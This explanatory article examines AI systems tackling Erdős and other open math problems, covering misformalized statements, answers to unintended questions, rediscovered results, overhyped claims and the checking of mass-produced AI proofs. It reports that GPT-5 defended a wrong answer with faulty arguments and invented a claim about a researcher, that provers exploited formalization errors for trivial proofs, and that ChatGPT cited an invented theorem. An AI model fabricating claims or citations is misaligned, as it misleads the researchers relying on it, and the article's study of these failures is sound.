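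The only mathematical mistake is the missing upper limit in problem 728. Translation accounts for 87% of the corrections, but the corrections cover only the faults that somebody noticed. A Lean expert can spot a misplaced bracket without knowing the field, but finding a mistake in an old paper takes someone who knows the purpose of the question. The table therefore probably understates the share of faults that come from the sources.

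### The 50 valid answers to unintended questions

When Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, 50 of its 63 valid answers did not address the intended question. Feng and colleagues traced some of these misreadings to omissions or copying errors in Erdős's papers or on Bloom's website. More often, Aletheia chose a different but legitimate reading of a technical term because nobody had given it the site's explanations of how it uses such terms.

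For example, it confused additive and Dirichlet convolution. For a set *A* of whole numbers, additive convolution counts the ways to write *n* as *a* + *b* with both numbers in *A*, and Dirichlet convolution counts the ways to write *n* as *a* · *b*. If *A* is the set of all positive whole numbers and *n* = 6, the additive count is five and the Dirichlet count is four.

Problem 66 shows how much can depend on the choice between the additive and Dirichlet counts, though Aletheia may not have misread this problem. The question is whether some set *A* makes the additive count, divided by log *n*, approach a limit other than zero. Adamczewski and Bloom included it among their 68 hard problems. With the Dirichlet count, the answer is no, and the proof takes one line. A prime *n* is a product only as 1 · *n* or *n* · 1, so its count is at most 2, and 2/log *n* tends to zero.

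Putting the site's definitions in the prompt would presumably have prevented many of the 50, but it would not have helped with faults in the definitions or the problems themselves.

A system that works through a whole list also tends to settle a larger share of the faulty statements than of the sound ones, because the faulty ones are usually easier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are faulty, and the system settles half of the faulty ones but only 2% of the sound ones. It then settles 25 faulty statements and 19 sound ones, so most of its solutions are to the wrong problem, even though 95% of the list is sound.

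The risk of misformalization depends on the list of problems. Human reviewers found no misformalization in AlphaProof Nexus's 44 OEIS results, and Adamczewski considers the risk relatively low for conjectures stated as simply as these.

### Problem 75

In the hardest case that Feng and colleagues describe, the answer was not trivial and the website had copied Erdős correctly.

A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An infinite graph can have an infinite chromatic number. The smallest infinite size, that of the whole numbers, is called ℵ₀, and the next is ℵ₁. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. As listed, problem 75 asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which, for every ε > 0, every subgraph with a large enough finite number *n* of vertices contains an independent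 set of more than *n*^(1−ε) vertices.

Aletheia found that a theorem published by Chris Lambie-Hanson in 2020 answers this. For any function *f*, the theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which every subgraph that needs *k* colours (*k* ≥ 3) has at least *f*(*k* − 3) vertices. Aletheia chose *f*(*x*) = 2^(2ˣ), so a subgraph with *n* vertices needs at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3 colours. For example, a subgraph with 65,536 vertices needs at most seven. Vertices of the same colour form an independent set, so the largest such set has at least a seventh of the vertices, or 9,363. The number of colours grows so slowly with *n* that the largest set eventually exceeds *n*^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

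The proof is correct, but outside experts told the team that it does not solve the problem Erdős intended. He wanted a graph that also has only ℵ₁ vertices. A graph that needs ℵ₁ colours has at least ℵ₁ vertices but can have far more, and the theorem Aletheia used sets no upper limit.

Another of the company's models tackled a stronger version, also on the site, in which the independent set must contain a fixed share of the *n* vertices. The model's graph has a vertex for each pair (*x*, *y*) from an ordered set, with *x* before *y*, and edges join (*x*, *y*) to (*y*, *z*). An independent set in a finite part can be found by randomly putting each element on the left or the right, then keeping the pairs with *x* on the left and *y* on the right. No edge joins two of these pairs, because the element they share would have to be on both sides. Each pair has a one-in-four chance of being kept,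 so some way of dividing the elements keeps at least *n*/4 pairs. But to make the chromatic number ℵ₁, the proof uses an ordered set with more than ℵ₁ elements, which the intended problem rules out. People also had to repair one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about infinite sizes.

Bloom's site took its wording from the 1995 paper in which Erdős admitted to repeating himself. That paper omits the limit on the number of vertices, but another of his papers from that year includes it, as does a 1982 paper he wrote with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi. The 1982 paper also contains essentially the same *n*/4 argument, which is enough to settle the version without the limit, so Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi could hardly have regarded that version as open.

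The missing condition is easy to misplace, even for people who are paying attention to it. In one sentence of their January paper, Feng and colleagues apply this limit to the finite subgraph instead of the whole graph, though their restatement of the problem states it correctly.

### Problem 124

In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Harmonic's system Aristotle to prove a statement of problem 124 in Lean. The problem starts from a list of different bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of one number per base, where each number has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base.

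A number whose digits in base *d* are all 0 or 1 is a sum of different powers of *d*. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now separates two versions of the problem. In the version Aristotle solved, the powers start at 1. In the other, which it attributes to *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), the powers start at *d*ᵏ for some *k* of at least 1, and the bases have no common factor. If the bases had a common factor, every sum in this version would be a multiple of it.

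Being able to use 1 makes the problem much easier. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao noted that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. This criterion applies to a list of whole numbers in order of size, starting with 1. If each entry is at most one more than the sum of the earlier entries, every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. This works because the sums of the earlier entries cover every whole number from 0 to their total *T*, and a new entry of at most *T* + 1 extends this range without leaving a gap.

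To apply the criterion, we list the powers of all the bases together and call the next entry *s*. For each base *d*, the powers already listed add up to at least (*s* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Since the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, the earlier entries total at least *s* − 1, as required. If the powers start higher, the guaranteed total falls short by a fixed amount. With bases 3, 4 and 7 and *k* = 1, it is only *s* − 4.

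Bloom confirmed that Aristotle's proof correctly answered a question Erdős had asked, but said the question was the easier of two versions. Erdős had posed it alone in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. He may have meant the harder version and miswritten it, though Bloom called this pure speculation. However, the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. Aristotle's answer is therefore technically correct, but it may not solve the problem Erdős had in mind.

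Separately, the Lean statement initially included an unintended extra condition that would have made the theorem weaker. Aristotle's proof did not use the condition, so the error did no harm.

### How people catch faulty statements

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every statement in the Formal Conjectures collection. Contributors now write most new statements with AI tools, and reviewers also use language models to compare the statements with their sources. This process catches many translation errors and sometimes improves the original problem. For example, attempts to formalize problem 978, about polynomial values that no high power divides, showed that it needed several extra conditions.

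Review still misses some errors. A later audit of 100 statements not labelled open found that 14 did not faithfully state the intended problem. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a proof could appear to establish more than it did. The audit may have missed other errors, and the error rate could be higher for open problems because nobody has yet tested their wording by proving them.

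Testing small cases is easy and catches many faults in definitions. The collection contains 2,144 test statements for this purpose. For example, a test that 1 + *x* has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty polynomial definition. Small cases also reveal some missing conditions. One of Ben Green's problems is whether, given two sets of numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members, some sum of a member of one and a member of the other must be composite. The Lean version left out the unstated condition that *N* is large, so it fails at *N* = 1, where the only sum is 1 + 1 = 2, a prime. But no small case would have exposed the fault in problem 75, which concerns the size of an infinite graph.

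The maintainers also regularly run AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs, and its results mostly expose misformalizations. For problem 918, it found a trivial solution to a draft that required certain subgraphs to have chromatic number exactly ℵ₀, whereas Erdős and Hajnal had written "at most ℵ₀" in 1968. The mathematician John Baez describes a similar case, problem 480, in which Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting a formalization error. Running a prover exposes a fault only when the fault makes the problem easy enough for the prover to solve. A fault that makes a statement harder, or impossible to prove, can go unnoticed while people spend money running AI systems on it.

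People therefore inspect every claimed solution to an open problem in the collection. This takes less work than checking the whole collection equally closely, and it focuses effort on the statements most likely to be faulty. The inspection requires judgment that Lean can't supply. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Joseph Myers points out that formalization can help separate Aletheia's flawed answers from its valid ones, but is less help in deciding whether the valid ones proved anything interesting.

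Even an expert who checks a solution may not be able to say simply whether it solves the right problem. AlphaProof Nexus worked on Problem 741, which uses the word "density", a term with several meanings. The system disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the version for lower density remains open. Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved. For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom tried to settle such questions beforehand. Where a problem allowed several readings, they chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

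An unexpectedly short proof is another warning sign. When the solution to problem 124 appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked on how short the proof was and asked for someone to check the statement before everyone "goes crazy". But some neglected problems really are easy. The solution to problem 652 takes about a page and answers the question Erdős meant to ask. Length is also a less reliable guide when a proof relies on a substantial theorem. Feng and colleagues found the flaw in 124 more obvious than the one in 75, where Aletheia's argument was brief but relied on Lambie-Hanson's nontrivial theorem.

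For a case like problem 75, the best check is to compare every version the author published and ask a specialist which one makes sense. Erdős often repeated his problems, so his other papers may contain the missing condition. This comparison isn't possible for a problem that its author wrote down only once.

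## Was the answer already known?

A valid proof of the intended statement may still repeat a published result. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement. Somebody has to search the literature, and answers to neglected problems often appear in unexpected places.

### Why old answers are hard to find

Some answers were published only as passing remarks. Problem 1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. In 1958 Erdős and two co-authors asked whether every such region casts a shadow of length at most 2 on some line. Pommerenke answered no in 1961, with a region whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. But his answer was a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. According to *Early science acceleration experiments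 with GPT-5*, even the person who reviewed his paper for MathSciNet, a standard index of mathematical publications, overlooked the comment.

Other answers are stated in different terms from the problem. Problem 515 asks whether, for certain functions *f* on the complex plane, some path to infinity keeps the integral of 1/|*f*|^λ finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than their average around it. The logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, so the theorem answers the question, but the paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.

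A paper may also prove something slightly different from what the problem requires. Solving problem 750 requires a graph with infinite chromatic number in which every set of *m* vertices contains nearly *m*/2 with no edges between them. In a 1982 paper, Erdős, Hajnal and Szemerédi built a graph in which, for any *m* vertices, nearly all of them can be split into two groups with no edges inside either group. A reader has to notice that the larger group is the set needed for problem 750.

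Some answers were never published in a journal. Most of the solution to problem 659 was in a 2014 blog post. The organisers of First Proof, the test built from unpublished research, tried to make sure that no answers were available beforehand. But Howlett reports that a partial proof for one question was soon found in an archived copy of Martin Hairer's website. Hairer, the mathematician who had set the question, had overlooked the proof.

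### The October 2025 announcement

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's site and thought problem 339 looked too approachable to be open. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers for which every large enough whole number is a sum of at most *r* members. The question is whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up at least some fixed share of all whole numbers.

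Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the problem in a 100-page paper that has roughly 700 citations, so checking every citation would have taken a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's page, and the model found a published solution on the first query. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that the model had "solved" the problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago".

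Sawhney then worked with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on academic leave to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 every problem listed as open and told it to search for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They found published solutions to ten problems, including 339, and useful partial results on ten others (eleven, in the posts at the time). eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes Sellke's announcement, which correctly described the ten as "listed as open".

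Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them "open for decades". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found references he hadn't known about. The phrase "previously unsolved" ruled out reading "found solutions" as a description of a literature search. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, the post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

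Some of the criticism was wrong in the other direction. Sawhney and Sellke had asked GPT-5 for references, and it supplied them, so Olson (2025) was wrong to write, in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". The references were generally accurate, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

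The search was useful. GPT-5 supplied the missing step for problem 750, and it translated and explained Pommerenke's German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them. For problem 515, it pointed out passages showing that the 1984 paper's definition of "subharmonic" was broad enough. Mathematicians normally have to guess the right search phrase, but Sawhney and Sellke could enter the problem itself. The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of October, so the two had corrected the status of between one and two percent of the list. Bloom himself said the model's literature search was "useful and impressive enough" without being exaggerated.

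### Solutions that turned out to be old

GPT-5 had been looking for published answers. When an AI system works out its own proof, an older answer can easily go unnoticed.

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. According to Quanta Magazine, he believed it was the first case of a language model "fully autonomously resolving an Erdős problem" that people had not solved. A few hours later, forum user KoishiChan pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman that had already settled the problem. Google DeepMind's team already knew of the paper, because Aletheia had cited it earlier that month. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

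A set of whole numbers is sparse if its share of the numbers up to *N* falls to zero as *N* grows. The problem asks whether every sparse set *A* has a set *B* such that each member of *A* is a sum of two members of *B*, and the number of members of *B* up to *N* becomes negligible compared with √*N*. The 1977 theorem says that for almost every set of *n* numbers up to *N*, any suitable *B* needs at least *n*/log *N* or √*N*/2 members, whichever is smaller. Sets with *n* about *N*^0.6 are sparse, but for large *N* almost all of them need a *B* with at least √*N*/2 members. Combining such sets at larger and larger scales gives an infinite *A* for which the answer is no, though Erdős and Newman worked out only the finite case in detail. Feng and colleagues find it puzzling that Erdős and Graham listed the question as a problem in 1980.

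Problem 397 has an even humbler source. Write *c*(*k*) for the binomial coefficient C(2*k*, *k*), so that *c*(1), *c*(2), *c*(3) and *c*(4) are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Are there only finitely many ways for two products of different *c*'s to be equal? Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every *k* from 3 up,

*c*(*k*) · *c*(2*k* − 2) · *c*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *c*(*k* − 1) · *c*(2*k*) · *c*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1)

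When *k* = 3, the first two factors on the left are 20 and 70, with product 1,400, and those on the right are 6 and 924, with product 5,544. The two sides are equal because 5,544 is exactly 3.96 times 1,400, and the last factor on the left, *c*(50), is exactly 3.96 times the last factor on the right, *c*(49). Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* records a formula that Neel Somani later obtained with ChatGPT. That formula is the same identity, with *k* written as *a* + 1.

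People then noticed that the question was a variant of a problem from an exam for choosing China's olympiad team, which the forum users yunxiu and littletush posted as *China Team Selection Test 2012*. The exam problem, which one commenter had called "too easy", asked for a proof that one product can be 2012 times the other in infinitely many ways. Dividing one solution of the exam problem by another cancels the 2012 and, if the sets involved don't overlap, gives a solution to Erdős's problem.

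Someone had also asked Erdős's question on MathOverflow, where Noam Elkies gave a different construction, though it isn't clear whether his produces infinitely many solutions. In *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients*, Yang, Togbé and Wu (2013) studied the same equation, except that each *c*(*k*) is divided by 4ᵏ. The two equations are equivalent whenever the values of *k* on each side have the same sum, as they do in Aletheia's solution, where 3 + 50 + 4 and 2 + 49 + 6 are both 57. Few people looking for problem 397 would think to search for that title.

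Problem 1089 asks how many points fit into *d*-dimensional space if there can be only a few different distances between them. The six corners of an octahedron, for example, have only two. Aletheia generalised this example by taking every string of *d* + 1 digits with exactly *s* ones and the rest zeros. Treated as points, these strings lie in a *d*-dimensional space and have at most *s* different distances between them. A theorem published in 1983 gives an upper limit on the number of points. For large *d*, this limit and the number of strings are both close to *dˢ*/*s*!, which settles Erdős's question about the growth rate. A 1981 paper by two of the 1983 paper's three authors had already answered that question in a remark.

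Problem 281 is different because its answer was already known, though the proof was apparently new. The problem starts with an infinite list of divisors. For each divisor, one chooses a remainder and removes every whole number that leaves that remainder. In 1980, Erdős and Graham considered lists for which the numbers left over have density zero, whatever remainders one chooses. They asked whether, for any small percentage, some fixed number of these removals is always enough to leave less than that percentage of the whole numbers.

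In January 2026 Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove that it is, with an argument from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that repeat the same step. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Terence Tao calling this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. KoishiChan then found a shorter route through two old theorems:

- Rogers' theorem says that, for given divisors, the most numbers are left when every chosen remainder is 0. With divisors 2 and 4, removing the multiples of both leaves half of all whole numbers. Removing the even numbers and those with remainder 1 on division by 4 leaves only a quarter.
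- This reduces the problem to removing multiples. In that case, a theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936 implies that the share left after the first *k* removals falls to zero as *k* grows.

Tao described the AI's proof as "rather different" from earlier ones. Feng and colleagues include problem 281 in their table of new autonomous results, but elsewhere in the paper list it with problems 1026, 397 and 333 among AI-assisted results that turned out to be redundant. Both descriptions are defensible, since the first refers to the proof and the second to the answer.

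Feng and colleagues write that human mathematicians' results are very rarely redundant in this way. They suspect it happens often with AI because the solutions are so simple that they would have attracted no attention if a person had found them. Of the eight correct solutions or partial solutions that Aletheia worked out itself, four were already known. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because the problems easiest for an AI system are also the ones that somebody is most likely to have solved in passing. Tao saw the same pattern in January. For many of the short solutions that AI had found entirely alone, people had located a very similar result with a similar proof.

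### Subconscious plagiarism

An AI system may also have learned an old solution during training and reproduced it without citing the source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". Even when the proof is correct, the original author gets no credit and the user believes the result is new.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a question that two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, had from the theory of error-correcting codes. It can be stated in terms of graphs. How many graphs on the same *n* points are needed so that every group of two or more points has an odd number of edges inside it in at least one graph? For three points, one triangle is enough, because each pair has one edge and the whole group has three.

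GPT-5 first gave Guruswami and Gopalan an answer of about *n* and defended it with faulty arguments. Its responses included the false claim that one of them had asked the question on a website and been told the answer was *n*. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant proof that at least *n*/2 graphs, rounded down, are needed. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this number is enough. They were excited to have an exact answer, until they learned that Noga Alon had published it nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was exactly the same as his.

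The researchers concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof. This is likely but not certain, because the proof relies on a classical theorem about polynomial equations that another mathematician might also have tried. The false starts don't show that the proof was original, since a model can make mistakes while reconstructing something it has partly memorised. After learning of Alon's paper, they put the question to GPT-5 Pro in a new session, and it named the paper and the theorem, so it would have been worth asking earlier.

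Feng and colleagues looked for copying by reading Aletheia's logs, which record its written reasoning and the pages it opened. For problem 659, for example, they confirmed that Aletheia hadn't opened the 2014 blog post during the run. But reading the logs can't reveal what was in the training data, or whether the model had absorbed the idea from another text based on the original.

While working on Problem 1089, Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper containing the remark, but the paper's 1983 sequel appears many times in its log. Feng and colleagues think the solution is very likely subconscious plagiarism, though it counts as an independent rediscovery under their definition.

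A source's date can rule out more than logs can. For instance, Wouter van Doorn's argument for problem 935 was too recent for Aletheia to have learned it in training. But for most neglected problems, the older source is decades old, so its date can't rule out that a model learned it in training. Two companies' models produced the same identity for problem 397, but this doesn't prove much, because both may have learned it from the same place, or it may be the easiest one to find.

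### How people check for novelty

The usual first step is now an AI search like Sawhney and Sellke's. After their work, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting unsuccessful searches on the problem pages too. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in print.

Failing to find a solution in the literature is only weak evidence that a problem is open. One search covered every problem listed as open, but it seems to have missed Paul O'Donnell's solution to problem 705, published in 2000. Aletheia found that solution two months after the search. A model also can't find a source that isn't online. *Rogers theorem on sieving* explains that the theorem behind the old route to problem 281 appeared in a 1966 book that was not available online, and that the theorem had only three known citations.

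Volunteers on the forum, such as KoishiChan, therefore still matter. A good write-up also makes it easier to compare a proof with earlier results. For example, Sothanaphan sets out the closest ones beside the proof of Problem 728, so a reader can see how much is new.

Feng and colleagues also sent their solutions privately to outside experts before publishing, and afterwards added notes to the paper as people reported older sources. Tao's wiki of AI contributions is updated as older sources turn up too, so the labels in both are provisional. The wiki's editors moved problem 281 to a different section when the earlier solution came to light.

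Feng and colleagues spent longer searching the literature than checking proofs, with good reason. A reader can stop checking a proof at its last line, or sooner after finding a fatal error. If a literature search finds nothing, someone has to decide when to stop, and an earlier solution may still be in another field, another language or a book that nobody has scanned.

The work is also harder to share, because a mathematician from another field can often spot a bad step but is less likely to know which old theorem implies the result. When a possible source turns up, someone has to read it closely to check whether its definitions match and whether it covers every case. For problem 659, the 2014 blog post left out one arrangement of four points, so the team that found it still had to decide how much of the answer it contained.

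Even when a search finds no earlier solution, it doesn't show how original the proof is. Epoch AI points out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method. Experts may need a long time to work out which idea, if any, is new.

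## How do mathematicians avoid being flooded with wrong solutions?

Specialists need time to check an answer for errors, compare it with the intended question and search for earlier solutions, but producing the answer may take very little. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result the company released in October 2026 used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. By comparison, the second round of First Proof needed 30 expert referees to judge 39 solutions.

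Thomas Bloom has described AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read. Any of them might contain a correct proof, but a mathematician would have to do a lot of work to check a paper that is probably wrong.

Until recently, authors did much of the filtering themselves. By long-standing custom, anyone who publishes a mathematical paper understands its argument, has checked it and takes responsibility for it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies, describes this custom in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Long papers also took months to write, so few people wrote one without good reason to think it was right. Now someone can send out a 150-page AI-generated proof that they cannot follow, so a proof's length no longer shows that anyone worked hard on it.

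### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of mathematicians' capacity to check AI proofs began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It had started training the model only on 28 August.

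Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Leech and colleagues, the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted.

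Many of these problems are not neglected. Leech and colleagues found 90 of them on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems. But the release shows what happens when hundreds of difficult proofs arrive on the same day, and the same could happen with obscure problems, which have fewer potential readers.

OpenAI said in the repository's introduction, which Fortnow (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It promised to fix such issues quickly and to keep every earlier version public. Constantin also reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which the same model had solved in September, doubted that anyone had properly checked all the results.

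The first corrections came within a day of the manuscripts' release. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. If either result is wrong, the proof fails, even if all its own steps are valid.

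OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts by 8 October, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. Leech and colleagues counted 14 repairs by 10 October and consider such repairs normal in research at this level.

### Why the reported figures differ

Some of the differences between reports are only rounding. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) mentions more than 350 findings and Signal Desk nearly 400, but both figures refer to the 372 families. Signal Desk's total of 719 manuscripts is the 722 minus the three that were withdrawn.

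The share with Lean proofs is less certain. The lowest figure comes from *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), by the French news site Actu Alt Plus.

| Source | Date | Reported as having a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus | 8 October | 162 of 722 manuscripts (22%) |
| Signal Desk | 9 October | 300 main results, compared with 719 manuscripts (42%) |
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | 42%, in a discussion of the 372 problems |

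OpenAI said it would add Lean proofs as it obtained them, so later counts can be higher. The sources may also have counted different things. 162 is 44% of 372, close to the other two figures, so Actu Alt Plus may have mistaken a count of families for a count of manuscripts. This is only a guess. On any of these counts, more than half of the release had no complete Lean proof.

Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that, even where a Lean proof existed, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem. This check should be quick for some results. The best-known paper in the release shows that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the primes are distributed, cannot lie in a certain region. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A mathematician can check those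 nine lines and rely on Lean to check the proof.

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the manuscripts, but they include only the fatal errors that people found in the first few days, so 0.4% isn't an error rate. OSVerify later found mistakes in all 11 preprints its developers tested, though the main conclusions held after correction. Small mistakes are therefore probably much more common than the 14 repairs suggest, while fatal ones may be rare. Eleven preprints are too few to show how rare, and they weren't chosen at random.

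### Choosing the problem

The results about the zeta function attracted readers immediately, but a proof about an obscure problem may never attract any. People who send out answers to neglected problems therefore need to remove as many wrong ones as they can before asking a specialist to read the rest.

Mathematicians can start by choosing problems that are correctly stated and still unsolved, since even a perfect proof is of little use otherwise. When Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems, 50 of its 63 valid answers did not address the intended question. Nine of the other 13 were already in the literature.

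Checking all 700 problems by hand beforehand would have taken more expert time than checking the 63 valid answers afterwards. An AI literature search takes little expert time, so mathematicians can run it on every problem in advance, as Sawhney and Sellke did with GPT-5. It misses some old solutions, but each one it finds saves an attempt and all the checks that follow. Mathematicians can usually wait until they have a promising answer before examining a problem's wording closely.

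Experts can also pick problems whose answers somebody wants, as Bloom did for the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős. Readers are then more willing to study the solutions. But this favours problems that already interest people, so it may pass over the most neglected ones.

### AI checks, then a formal proof

An AI checker can then read the drafts. This takes less work than a formal proof, so it makes sense to do it first. In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 drafts are right. The checker passes 90 of the right ones and 190 of the wrong ones.

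LeanMarathon's formalizations cost about $150 per main theorem. At that price, trying to formalize all 2,000 drafts would cost $300,000, or $3,000 for each correct draft. Trying only the 280 that passed the checker would cost $42,000, or about $470 for each correct draft among them.

The checker adds little to the cost. Liu estimates that a check with OSVerify costs under $5 on a $200-a-month subscription, so checking all 2,000 drafts would cost less than $10,000. The total is then about a sixth of the cost of formalizing every draft, but ten correct proofs are lost.

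These sums assume that a failed formalization costs as much as a successful one. It could easily cost more, because an agent that cannot finish a proof may keep working until its budget runs out. In that case, removing wrong drafts beforehand would save even more.

Experts can reasonably ask anyone who wants their attention to supply a formal proof. This shifts much of the work of checking from the reader to the sender, and a sender who has to pay $150 for each claim has a reason to be selective. The reader can then use SafeVerify or Comparator to confirm, with little effort, that the proof matches a given formal statement.

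A formal proof can still answer the wrong question or repeat an old result. The requirement also excludes some correct solutions, because in some fields Mathlib lacks the definitions needed even to state a theorem. AGMAI therefore asks AI companies to formalize proofs "as far as possible". If this would cause unacceptable delays, it asks them to state how complete the formalization is, for example that it assumes certain standard results.

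A meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October also left formal proof optional. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction of formal libraries. This seems the right balance for now, because requiring formal proof would work well for conjectures about whole numbers but badly for much of geometry.

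### Quick human triage, then specialists

People who aren't specialists can do the next round of checking. If a proof is formal, they mainly need to compare a short statement with the original problem. If it is informal, they can look for a trivial reading of the question, or check whether the cited papers contain the results attributed to them. Even a reader who couldn't follow the geometry could have caught the invented theorem in ChatGPT's answer to First Proof's problem 4 by looking up the citation.

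After this round, specialists had to read only 27 of Aletheia's 212 answers closely. But the round also set aside at least 36 valid answers, most of which probably solved trivial versions of the problem.

Review by specialists takes the most effort of any filter and is the hardest to replace. OpenAI wrote that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review" when it submitted its answers to First Proof in February. Specialists also miss errors, and they can disagree about whether a gap matters, as they did with Aletheia's answer to problem 1051.

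Finding the right specialist is a task in itself, because an AI system may use a technique from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, Roman Sauer describes seeing one of his own techniques in the released solutions. He had used the technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". An editor who chose referees only by the subject of those problems might well have overlooked him.

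Most of this reading earns a mathematician little credit. The Harvard meeting recommended that universities recognise a wider range of scholarly work and change their incentives to match. Its report suggests changes to review and hiring that departments could adopt immediately, though many of the recommended changes may temporarily add to staff workloads. Without some such change, expert reading depends on goodwill, and there will be more drafts to read as computing power grows.

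### Rules for authors

In January 2023, the preprint server arXiv, where mathematicians commonly post papers before publication, said that authors must report significant use of generative AI, may not list an AI tool as an author, and remain fully responsible for everything in the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took a similar position the following month. First-time contributors to arXiv generally need an endorsement from an established author.

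When authors disclose that a language model wrote a proof, readers know to check the references and not to take fluent terminology as a sign of competence. But disclosure doesn't remove wrong proofs, and it relies on authors being honest. If readers skip every paper with an AI statement, authors have a reason to leave the statement out.

The rule about responsibility should help more, because it requires the author to be the first reader again. But an editor cannot easily tell whether an author has understood a 100-page argument or only agreed to be named on it.

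Bloom's site relies more on public discussion. Users post claimed solutions in the comments under a problem, others examine them there, and a claim doesn't change the problem's official status until Bloom accepts it. One such discussion showed that the first proof for problem 728 was only a partial result. Checking claims takes volunteers' time, but they choose which ones to read, and later visitors can see what they found.

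### Keeping a record, including the failures

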